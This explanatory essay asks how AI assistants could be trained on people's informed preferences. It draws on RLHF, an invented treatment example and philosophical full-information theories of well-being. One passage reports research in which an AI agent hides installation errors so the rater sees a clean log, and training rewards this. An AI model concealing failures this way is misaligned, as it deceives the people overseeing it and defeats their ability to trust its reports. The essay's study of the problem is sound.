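# Defining, eliciting and learning people's informed preferences to set the goals of AI systems

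## What informed preferences are and why AI systems might be trained on them

An informed preference is what a person would want if they had the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers and economists use the idea to say when giving people what they want makes their lives better, since people often want things because of a mistake. Developers shape today's AI assistants largely by asking people which of several answers they like best, and people who lack a relevant fact can prefer a worse one. One proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human aims and values, is for assistants to learn people's informed preferences instead.

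### Kinds of preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, so liking coffee is not by itself a preference.

A stated preference is one that a person reports in words or ratings, as when a commuter tells a survey that she would rather take the train than drive. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. If the same commuter drives four days out of five, the observer concludes that she prefers driving. The simplest rule for such inferences is that if she chooses X when Y was also available, she likes X at least as much as Y.

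But her choice depends on her beliefs as well as her wants. Suppose she drives because she thinks the train takes an hour, but a new timetable has cut the journey to 35 minutes. If she would switch on learning this, her informed preference is for the train. That matches what she told the survey, but it could just as easily have differed from both her survey answer and her behavior.

An informed preference concerns what someone would want under conditions that may not hold, so surveys and observations of behaviour don't record it. A definition therefore has to describe those conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without reasoning errors. *Preferences*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, uses the term "idealized preferences" and requires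 perfect information and judgement. An idealisation procedure is a specified way of getting from a person's actual attitudes to these improved ones, and the informed standpoint is the position, real or hypothetical, that the procedure defines. According to the encyclopedia entry, there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

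### How a rater's ignorance becomes part of the goal

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Without further training, it reproduces the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, people rank different answers by a criterion such as helpfulness. If several people have ranked the same answers, the developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Next, a second program, the preference model, learns from the rankings to score any answer, including ones nobody has rated. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Some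 newer methods train the language model directly on the rankings, without a separate preference model, but the rankings still determine the goal.

In an invented example, a patient asks an assistant about a treatment. Answer A is short and reassuring. Answer B also states a serious side effect. Raters who know nothing about the treatment prefer A 70% of the time, while informed raters prefer B 80% of the time.

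A developer who asks only the uninformed raters gets a preference model that scores A above B. Training then pushes the assistant toward the higher-scoring answer, so a 70 to 30 majority among raters can lead it to give answer A to nearly every patient. If patients resemble the raters, 80 in 100 of them would have wanted B had they been informed. Training on the informed raters instead can lead the assistant to give B to nearly every patient, including the 20 in 100 who would not have picked it.

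The data record that a rater picked A, but not why. One rater may pick A because it is clearer and another because they have never heard of the side effect, yet both choices add the same amount to A's score. The assistant's goal therefore comes to reflect the second rater's lack of knowledge, even though nobody in the example made a technical mistake. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that RLHF treats all feedback uniformly, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

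If the two groups of raters differ only in what they know, then knowing the facts raises support for B from 30 to 80 in 100, so at least half of the uninformed raters would change their answer if they learned them. The 20 who still choose A need not be confused, because an informed preference need not be a preference for more information. Some people who know that a treatment carries a serious risk would still rather have the short version.

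It is hard to say how often real raters behave like the invented ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) offers a closer parallel. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions of the kind patients ask. The laypeople rated all the models favourably, with little difference between them. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians scored as more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. But for Google's Gemini, laypeople's trust rose with the physicians' accuracy scores. Lay judgement was therefore not always misleading, and fifteen raters are far too few to show how often it is.

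Even an expert can be an uninformed rater if they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes deliberately simple cases in which an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log file. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, which leaves a clean log when an installation fails, and RLHF can end up favouring this. If the rater judges short logs too harshly, training can instead favour needlessly long ones.

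Giving people the facts they lack can make them better informed. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* pooled 39 randomised trials of materials designed to help patients choose, and estimated that the aids raised knowledge scores by 14 points out of 100 compared with usual care. This estimate doesn't show how many patients came to want something different.

The ratings also may not express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they filtered out highly inconsistent raters in two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering changes who is in the pool, so the flips do not establish that the new verdicts are right, but they do show that a substantial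 part of the training signal can depend on whose answers the developer counts.

Whether replacing uninformed raters with informed ones solves the problem depends on what the raters are there to do, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may simply extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about some fact, in which case those with relevant expertise should take priority and the developer may leave the others out. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave, in which case selecting them for expertise undermines that authority by making them less representative. The treatment case mixes these roles. How dangerous the side effect is seems a question for people who know medicine, but how much a patient should hear about it is at least partly for patients to decide.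 Informed preferences are meant to combine the expert's knowledge with the patient's authority, since they are what the ordinary patient would want given the expert's facts.

### Six possible targets

"Human values" can mean many things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six goals that an AI system might align with. The last column of the table applies each goal to the treatment question.

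| Target | What the system acts on | The patient's question |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal request | Answers the words typed and nothing else |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the request | Works out that the patient is deciding whether to accept the treatment |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows | Gives the kind of answer that patients tend to choose, probably A |
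| Informed preferences | What the person would want with the facts and sound reasoning | Gives B to most patients |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | Gives whichever answer leads to the better life, liked or not |
| Values | What is morally right, by the lights of the person or society | Follows a principle, such as a right to know about serious risks |

Literal obedience fails when people ask for something they don't actually want, as King Midas did. Following their intentions is better, but those can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, are attractive because the data exist and economists have long studied them. They are limited in practice because many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and because behaviour provides little evidence about what people prefer in rare situations, such as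 emergencies.

Gabriel then finds three deeper faults. First, people prefer things that harm them, because they do not know the effects, are addicted, discount the future too steeply, or want to hurt themselves. Second, people have preferences about other people's conduct, for example about their sexuality, and some preferences are plainly malicious, so a system that automatically counted them all could restrict the freedom or happiness of others. Third, preferences adapt to deprivation. Gabriel follows the economist Amartya Sen in arguing that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may become reconciled to it and want less than they are entitled to.

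These criticisms concern behaviour, whereas *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classes a rater's comparison as a stated preference. Using stated preferences instead of behaviour helps little, because a rater who picks A can be sincere but uninformed.

A system aligned with informed preferences, as Gabriel defines them, does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". That should remove many errors that come from missing information and poor reasoning, such as that of the patient who would think again on learning of the side effect, but it corrects some of the three faults less reliably than others. It removes the effects of addiction and steep discounting only if the idealisation procedure counts them as errors of reasoning. Someone who wants to police the neighbours' private lives may still want to, however many facts they learn.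 In the case of adaptation, a woman who learns what others in her position receive may start to want it too, or she may have lowered her hopes for so long that the news changes nothing.

### Objections to informed preferences

Turning observed preferences into informed ones means correcting them, which requires a standard. Gabriel points out that the approach is therefore no longer strictly empirical. A developer can observe that 70% of raters chose A, but no observation can establish that not knowing about the side effect is a defect to correct but never having met anyone who suffered it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about "laundering" preferences, which means filtering them before using them to judge someone's welfare. If other people decide which of a person's preferences count, paternalism becomes hard to avoid.

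Another objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that full information and instrumental rationality (the ability to choose good means to one's ends) are compatible with any end. A man who wants to injure his brother will, once better informed, want a more effective way to do it. Some philosophers reply that reason also governs the choice of ends, so there is something irrational about spending one's life counting blades of grass while neglecting health and friendships. Gabriel regards this richer notion of rationality as contested and indeterminate. That seems right for this purpose, because a developer who built it into the definition of informed preferences would be presenting a moral theory as a standard of good reasoning.

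These objections narrow the role of informed preferences. Relying on them can correct for ignorance and faulty inference, but something else has to limit what a system may do for a well-informed person with bad aims. Gabriel looks to principles chosen by a fair procedure for that limit. Later, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society.

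Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems should not target preferences at all, but follow the normative standards that fit their social role, such as those of a good assistant. This handles the treatment case, since a good medical adviser mentions serious side effects whatever the raters like. But they also want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on these standards. People would still need to be informed, because an agreement they reach in ignorance has the same flaw as a rating they give in ignorance.

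In practice, developers mix these targets. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic intends its assistant Claude to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user". Anthropic wants Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals and unstated standards, and to respect the user's autonomy while caring about their long-term wellbeing. This list includes both intentions and interests in Gabriel's sense. Some of these aims can conflict, for example when a patient wants only good news, and the document leaves Claude to balance them using its judgement.

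### What the research literature aims at

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% worked from principles, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. The review also describes a shift toward using AI judges in place of human raters. Training on an AI judge's feedback, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), makes it harder to see whose preferences are at stake.

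These figures depend on how the reviewers built their sample. They began with four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers citing them were likely to lean on preferences. The 79% is also uncertain, because annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, and a statistic that discounts chance agreement (1 would be perfect) came to 0.22. Still, *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, a review of 172 articles, likewise finds that the term is often used imprecisely, and it tries to supply a better definition.

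### From a definition to a trained system

A developer who wants to train on informed preferences must first specify the informed standpoint. For the patient, that means saying whether the relevant facts include only the side effect or also its frequency and the alternative treatments, and what would count as reasoning badly about them. The developer must then elicit judgements from people who occupy that standpoint or come close to it, for example by briefing raters before they compare A with B. Raters see only a tiny share of the questions patients ask, so the developer must generalise from their judgements, using a preference model or another form of value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, words or judgements. Informed people will still disagree, as the 80 and the 20 do, so the developer of a single assistant has to combine their views or find a way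 to serve them separately. Finally, someone has to check the result, because a system that gives answer B may have learned the raters' informed judgement, or only the slant of the briefing or a preference for longer answers.

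## Specifying what the informed person knows and how they reason

Long before language models, philosophers tried to explain what makes something good for a particular person. Many answered that it is whatever the person would want if fully informed. These accounts are called full-information theories.

Anyone who defines a person's informed preferences has to decide which facts the informed person has, how vividly they grasp those facts, which reasoning errors to remove, and how much else about the person may change. They must also decide whether to ask what the informed person wants for themselves, or what that person would want their actual, less informed self to want.

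### Five formulations

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), relied on real people to judge which pleasures are better. He held that the better of two pleasures is the one that "all or almost all who have experience of both" prefer, apart from any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says this test helped inspire full-information theories, and restates it for one person who is fully acquainted with both options.

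Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), described a person's good as what they would now desire if all the consequences of every course open to them were "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination". Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant information to mind. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) summarizes this test in Brandt's phrase "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The economist John Harsanyi (1982) appealed to the preferences a person would have if they had "all the relevant factual information", reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice".

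In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines an improved version, A+, of an actual person, A. A+ has full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Railton holds that what is good for A depends on what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's circumstances.

| | Facts | How the person grasps them | Errors removed | Other changes | Whose wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
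| Mill | What both pleasures are like | By experience | None named | None, since the judges are real people | The judges' own |
| Sidgwick | All consequences of every available course | In imagination | Errors of foresight | None named | The person's own, now |
| Brandt | Established facts | Vividly and repeatedly | Errors of fact and logic | Desires that don't survive criticism disappear | The corrected person's own |
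| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | Not stated | Careless or agitated reasoning | Antisocial preferences are left out on moral grounds | The corrected person's own |
| Railton | Everything about the person, their circumstances and the laws of nature | Completely and vividly | Bad choice of means to ends | Unlimited cognitive powers | What the informed self wants the actual self to want |

One important difference in the first column is that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only established facts, as Murphy (1999) points out in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. If doctors will not discover a treatment's side effect until 2030, Sidgwick's informed patient knows about it today and Brandt's does not. Loeb objects that limiting the facts to the science of the day makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. This objection is awkward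 for a definition of the good, but a developer can only brief raters on what somebody already knows, so the practical answer is to date the briefing and revise it.

A definition of informed preferences must also specify which errors to remove. Many economists require preferences to be transitive, which means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Suppose a patient prefers pills to surgery, surgery to waiting, and waiting to pills, and will pay £10 for each switch to something she prefers. If she starts with pills, she will pay to switch to waiting, then to surgery, then back to pills. She will have spent £30 to end up where she began, which is a good reason to call the pattern an error. Fear is harder to classify. A frightened patient may give a side effect more weight than a calm patient would, and Harsanyi's formula doesn't settle whether the fear distorts her judgement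 or expresses how much she minds the side effect.

Railton's account corrects people's choice of means but not of ends. He accepts that things others find repulsive may turn out to be in some people's interest, and would rather call those things morally or aesthetically bad than deny that they could be good for anyone. Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This protects other people, but it is a moral filter that would apply however much the person learned.

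### Asking the informed self for advice

The choice in the last column can reverse the result. As Railton notes, A+ presumably wants no more information, because there is none left to get. But A may need it badly. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for himself, learning anything would never be good for A. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, in which the condition used to define something changes the thing being defined. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents the question of what A+ wants A to want as a way to avoid it.

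The same problem arises in the treatment example. A patient who already knows everything about the treatment gains nothing from answer B's warning about the side effect, and may prefer answer A because it is shorter. But she may well choose B if asked which answer she would want her uninformed self to receive. A developer who briefs raters and then asks which answer they like better could therefore collect preferences that suit only people who have read the briefing.

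Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but he would still want Lonnie to want them. On Railton's account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Imagining what Lonnie-Plus would want is a way to work out what those facts make good for Lonnie, so it can give the wrong answer.

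Railton himself acknowledges that errors could arise because informing someone may alter the psychology it was supposed to reveal, and because A+ may be unable to set aside his present desires when he imagines being A. He compares this to the way asking people about their preferences affects their answers.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The best-known objection to these theories is in Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). It concerns whole lives, because a fully informed person would know what every life open to them would be like.

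1. The informed self's preferences settle how good each possible life would be for the person, so the informed self must judge every life accurately.
2. Nobody can judge some lives accurately from a description. They would have to live them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. If the informed self lives the lives in turn and remembers them all, the earlier ones colour the later ones.
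5. If the informed self forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers every memory at the end, they then judge the lives from an outlook that belonged to none of them, and may misjudge what living them was like.
6. So neither method yields someone who judges every life accurately.

If an informed self remembers every life it has tried, its preferences can depend on the order in which it tried them. Suppose it tries life in a monastery and rates it 8 out of 10, then tries life as a trial lawyer, finds it vulgar and rates it 5. In the opposite order, it rates the law 8 and the monastery, which now seems dull, 4, so the order decides which life it prefers. Averaging the two orders gives the law 6.5 and the monastery 6, but this assumes that both orders deserve equal weight. Ten lives would have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Railton had already recognized the danger. He suggested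 that one might work out what A+ wants through a series of small changes in belief, but called it "a big if" whether their order makes no difference.

Sobel adds that informed selves at different times may disagree, with no obvious way to choose among them. An informed self accustomed to perfection might even decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might think they would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage.

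Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering personality. People imagine a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in, for example, both the religious and the secular lives they might lead. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains why choosing between lives differs from choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes, but choosing between sympathetic attention to others and resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives from the inside, the adviser would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not impossible.

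Loeb agrees with much of this but emphasizes practical limits more. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and the verdict might change with each new piece of information.

In *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger Gwern collects several replies that each reject a different premise. Stephen Campbell denies that the informed self must be perfectly accurate, and proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties. Anton Tupa denies that someone must live a life to evaluate it, since knowing facts about it may be enough. Beaulieu argues that a person with enough memory could appreciate conflicting outlooks.

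Campbell's reply seems the most useful for AI training, where a procedure that is usually right may be good enough. It is harder to reconcile with a theory on which the informed self's verdict makes something good, because the verdict then could not be wrong. Railton can accept the reply more easily, since he holds that the underlying facts about the person are what make something good. Tupa's reply is convincing for some facts and not for others. A patient can learn from a leaflet that a drug causes deafness in 2 of 100 people, but it is less clear that she can learn from it what being deaf is like.

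### Whether the informed self has authority

Even if a fully informed adviser could exist, Rosati also doubts that the actual person would have to care what this adviser wants. Her premise is that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what the person cares about. To understand every option, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. Norlin gives the example of someone without empathy who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but she may be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than a chocolate-hater would be by those of an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate.

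Loeb argues more bluntly that the informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's motives should matter, even his motives on that person's behalf. Asking the counterpart for advice doesn't remove this difficulty, because the advice still comes from the changed person.

Railton thinks people would care what they would want with full information. Someone who wonders whether a desire is good for them usually suspects that they know too little or have not thought clearly. Learning that they would reject the desire with full information would presumably confirm that suspicion and count against acting on the desire. This is a psychological prediction, and it seems more plausible for a patient who learns about a side effect than for someone whose adviser has acquired a new personality. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and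 Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), Rosati is herself unsure of the objection, and allows that the adviser may have authority as long as the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it.

### Advice the actual person could accept

Shemmer raises a different objection, that A+ needs some standard for deciding what to want for A. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning good for the neighbour. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the definition circular, since benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

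Shemmer therefore considers four readings of Railton. In the first and simplest, A+ just wants A to have a different desire. But A would then have to change their mind suddenly, with nothing in A's experience to explain it, and a reasonable adviser wouldn't usually want that. In the second, A+ imagines that A has all the information too, but this makes A identical to A+, so there is no point in asking for advice. In the third, A learns what A+ recommends and adopts it, but this still sets no standard for what A+ should recommend. The fourth, the only one Shemmer doesn't reject, adds a standard. A+ may recommend only what A could reasonably accept, because A+ could justify it to A or to somebody A has good reason to trust.

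This works well when a man is about to drink petrol that he takes for gin, because he wants to stay alive and a test could show him what is in the glass. It works badly for tastes. If A has eaten only chocolate ice cream and A+ has discovered that vanilla is wonderful, nothing A already wants gives him a reason to believe it. Shemmer also imagines a man who wants to see a good action film, goes to one and hates it, when he would have loved a drama. His informed self knows this in advance but cannot justify advising him to see the drama, because the action film really is a good one. Most people would still say the drama would have been better for him. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or that intuition.

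Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also finds a problem with things that people want for their own sake. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know that there is a music festival nearby. Railton's account is circular if observers must already know that music is good for David in order to tell what informed David would advise. They could instead infer the advice from David's present love of music, but then his good depends on his current attitudes, and the account leaves out people who have never heard music. Or they could infer it from a love of music that David would acquire once informed, but then it is unclear what the festival offers someone who feels nothing for music now.

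The last of these worries seems overstated. Sobel observes that a person who has never wanted pineapple, but would love the taste, can still benefit from eating it. But Shemmer and Zhuang do establish that informed advice is easiest to defend when it concerns how to get something the person already wants. In the treatment case, the side effect bears on something most patients already want, which is to avoid serious harm.

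### When the facts concern one decision

In their objections, Sobel and Rosati assume that the informed person knows everything about every option. Norlin suggests asking instead what someone would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept the result. Murphy also allows that a theory requiring less information might escape both critics' objections. But he does not recommend one, because he holds that a person's good lies in getting what they actually desire and sees no principled reason to move to informed desires at all. David Enoch later raised a different form of this challenge.

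Despite his earlier criticism, Sobel offers the reason that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. For example, someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might cleanse her palate between flavours and taste them in different orders, without any view about which one she ought to prefer.

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of these theories. It distinguishes ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed ones, which require accurate information and considered judgement about the choice at hand. Information and consistency come in degrees, so a preference can count as informed even if neither is perfect. Fumagalli accepts that the standard objections cast doubt on ideal preferences but argues that they fail against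 informed ones.

One of those objections is that economists who correct people's preferences must imagine a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Fumagalli replies with a test from the economist Douglas Bernheim. A choice is a mistake under this test if the person's view of the options conflicts with the information available to them, and they would choose differently without that misunderstanding. For example, someone might pick answer A because she believes the treatment is harmless, even though the leaflet in her hand describes its harms. Her choice is a mistake if she would switch answers on understanding the leaflet, but picking A with the facts clearly in mind would not be one.

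Another objection is that people's choices shift with the wording of the question, so there may be no single informed preference to find. Fumagalli answers that researchers can often identify a range. Suppose a patient accepts a risk of up to 5% when a leaflet describes the chance of avoiding harm, but only up to 3% when it describes the chance of suffering it. She accepts a 2% risk and refuses an 8% risk under either description. Her preference is unsettled only for risks between 3% and 5%.

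This is a good defence of modest specifications, but it doesn't specify how much information the person should have. Fumagalli says the amount may vary with the person and the choice, and concedes that reconstructing informed preferences usually involves assumptions about what welfare is.

Much of the case against full information doesn't apply when people need only a limited set of facts about one treatment. Nobody has to live several lives or spend the time that Loeb objected to. The order of the facts can still matter, since a rater who reads about the side effect first may judge the benefits differently, but a developer can vary the order and measure the difference. The adviser is recognisably the same patient with a few more facts, which answers most of the worry about her authority. That worry still applies if the briefing changes what she cares about, as an hour of harrowing interviews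 might.

A limited briefing still can't convey what people understand about a side effect only by living with it. People may also still disagree over time, since a patient who has adjusted to hearing loss may judge it less severely than one who is about to risk it. Limiting the briefing also adds a problem that full information did not have, because someone must decide which facts to leave out.

### A specification for the treatment question

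Suppose the treatment relieves symptoms in 60 of 100 patients, compared with 40 of 100 who go without it, and causes permanent hearing loss in 2 of 100. The relevant facts should include these frequencies and the alternatives, because a rater who learns only that the side effect exists may imagine that it is common. Accounts from patients can make hearing loss easier to picture, but one account from a patient who lost hearing and one from a patient who did not would suggest even odds unless the true frequency appears beside them. A project could write:

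1. Each rater is an adult who could one day need this treatment.
2. Before comparing answers, the rater reads a dated fact sheet. It gives the benefits, the frequency and severity of hearing loss, the main alternatives (including no treatment) and what doctors do not yet know. It recommends nothing.
3. The rater reads short accounts by patients with and without hearing loss, with the frequency of each outcome beside them. A rater counts as informed after correctly answering factual questions about the sheet.
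4. The rater then answers this question: "Think back to before you read the fact sheet. Which answer would you want the assistant to have given you?"
5. Errors are reasons that contradict the sheet, rankings that go in a circle, and choices that change when the two answers swap places. Staff point out an error and let the rater choose again. They never change a choice themselves.
6. Fear, caution, religious conviction and a wish for a short answer are not errors, and nobody tries to alter them.
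7. The rater gives a reason that a patient who had not read the sheet could understand and check. A matter of taste, such as preferring a gentler tone, needs no further justification, but staff record it separately.
8. If the choice stays unstable, staff record it as undecided.

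## Whether one informed standpoint can be chosen without favouring it arbitrarily

Another team could write a different specification for the same treatment without making a mistake. Suppose three teams work with the same patient, Ruth. The first gives her the fact sheet and immediately asks whether she wants the treatment. The second gives her the sheet and has her spend an afternoon wearing headphones that imitate hearing loss before asking. The third gives her the sheet and asks a month later, when she has had time to calm down. After the sheet alone, Ruth thinks losing her hearing would be 6 times as bad as relief from her symptoms would be good. After the headphones she says 15 times, and after the month she says 8.

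Out of 100 patients, the treatment relieves symptoms in 20 more than no treatment would, and 2 lose hearing. If all 100 felt as Ruth does, the benefit would be 20 units of relief, and the harm would be the number who lose hearing multiplied by her figure. The table shows the harm for the real treatment and for two imaginary versions, one with a lower risk and one with a higher risk. Ruth accepts the treatment whenever the harm is below 20.

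| What Ruth does first | Her figure | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 2 in 100 | Risk of 4 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sheet | 6 | 6, accepts | 12, accepts | 24, declines |
| Reads it, then wears the headphones | 15 | 15, accepts | 30, declines | 60, declines |
| Reads it, then waits a month | 8 | 8, accepts | 16, accepts | 32, declines |

At the real risk of 2 in 100, Ruth's informed preference depends on the procedure. She knows the same frequencies each time and never contradicts herself, so a developer can't choose between the procedures by looking for an error. A developer who says that the headphones help her grasp what is at stake, or that they only frighten her, is already making a judgement about what good reflection is.

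### Enoch's dilemma

The philosopher David Enoch raised a general version of this problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). His target includes subjectivism about a person's good, the view that things are good for people because they want them.

Enoch compares idealising someone's desires to improving a watch. Anyone who wants to know the time has good reason to check the battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But if the watch determined the time, so that pointing to three made it three o'clock, a new battery would serve no purpose, because even a slow watch would be right.

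Subjectivists hold that a person's desires determine what is good for her, so it is unclear what anyone gains by improving those desires first. If subjectivists rely on people's actual desires, they get bad answers. Sobel mentions a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the two of them are incompatible. Idealised desires give better answers, but the natural explanation is that they come closer to an independent truth about what is good for people, and subjectivists deny that there is one.

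Enoch considers other reasons for idealising and finds most of them inadequate. He argues that a theory's plausible answers are not enough to justify idealising, because philosophers could devise many theories that give the same answers. People who wonder whether something is good for them do try to learn more about it, but Enoch thinks they do this because they believe in facts about value that don't depend on them. He makes one large concession, that a subjectivist may say ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer the idealised account as a repair. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of these theories, including Brandt and Railton, offered them as repairs of this kind.

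Developers face a practical form of the dilemma when they choose a procedure for identifying a patient's informed preferences. If they use those preferences as evidence about something else, such as her future health, they can compare procedures by how well their results predict it. If the goal is to satisfy her informed preferences, developers have nothing further to check the procedures against.

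### How far Sobel's reply reaches

Sobel replies that idealisation can track an independent fact that isn't about value, such as what an option would be like. The ice-cream taster's precautions, for example, only help her find out how each flavour tastes. A desire that rests on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for the real option. The woman, for instance, wants to marry her sweetheart as she imagines him. Someone who thinks that people's wants determine their good therefore has a reason, within that view, to care whether they picture the option accurately.

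Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they already believed in. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, which would make full information a poor way to secure a particular answer. He also does not accept that a person's good must match their actual desires to avoid being alien to them. Visitors to a town ask residents which restaurants are good, and it would be odd for them to refuse the advice because it might create new desires.

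Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but it seems to work for information. It explains why Ruth should know about the hearing loss, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether she ought to accept the treatment.

Sobel's reasoning does less to support other changes to a person. Calm, empathy and consistency may be good qualities in an adviser, but on this reasoning they need a separate defence unless they help someone see the option accurately. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast, and his earlier objection to full information suggests that some forecasts are impossible.

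Sobel also discusses an anonymous referee's objection that the ice-cream taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so tasting told her about the means to that end without changing the end itself. Sobel answers that Enoch cannot rely on this distinction, because Enoch also demands a reason for favouring the things people want for their own sake. That is a fair answer to Enoch, but neither it nor the ice-cream example shows that information should change anyone's ends.

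Sobel counts what an option feels like among the facts, which seems to favour the headphones. But an afternoon of simulated deafness may convey the initial shock and not what deafness is like in the tenth year, when Ruth might have adjusted. It also doesn't show her what ten more years of untreated symptoms would be like. A team can therefore use his standard to improve the headphones, but not to choose between two equally accurate presentations that leave her with different figures.

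The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides of this debate have overlooked that idealisation can play quite different roles in a subjectivist theory. Sobel's reason for giving people information, at least, doesn't automatically justify everything else philosophers have put into the informed standpoint.

### Three ways to pick a procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes the view that idealised attitudes determine value as something like his best guess about ethics, but explains why it troubles him. He imagines a robot whose program has a slot containing its goal, which is to make as many paperclips as possible. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent without changing the slot and confirm that it still pursued paperclips, but anyone who wanted to know its goal could simply read the slot. People have no such slot. Their wants, beliefs and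 habits are tangled together, and the idealisation procedure has to make something coherent out of them. Requiring the procedure to leave people's values unchanged therefore makes little sense, because on this view their values are whatever it produces.

One option is to look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they think of it. Carlsmith finds full information the most promising candidate, partly because it prevents plain mistakes. His example is Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but would stop caring in this way if he knew it was an unfeeling robot made by aliens. But Carlsmith lists eight cases in which someone seems to want the wrong thing, and only Alfred's is straightforwardly due to missing information. Harriet, for example, knows all the relevant facts but still wants a co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't.

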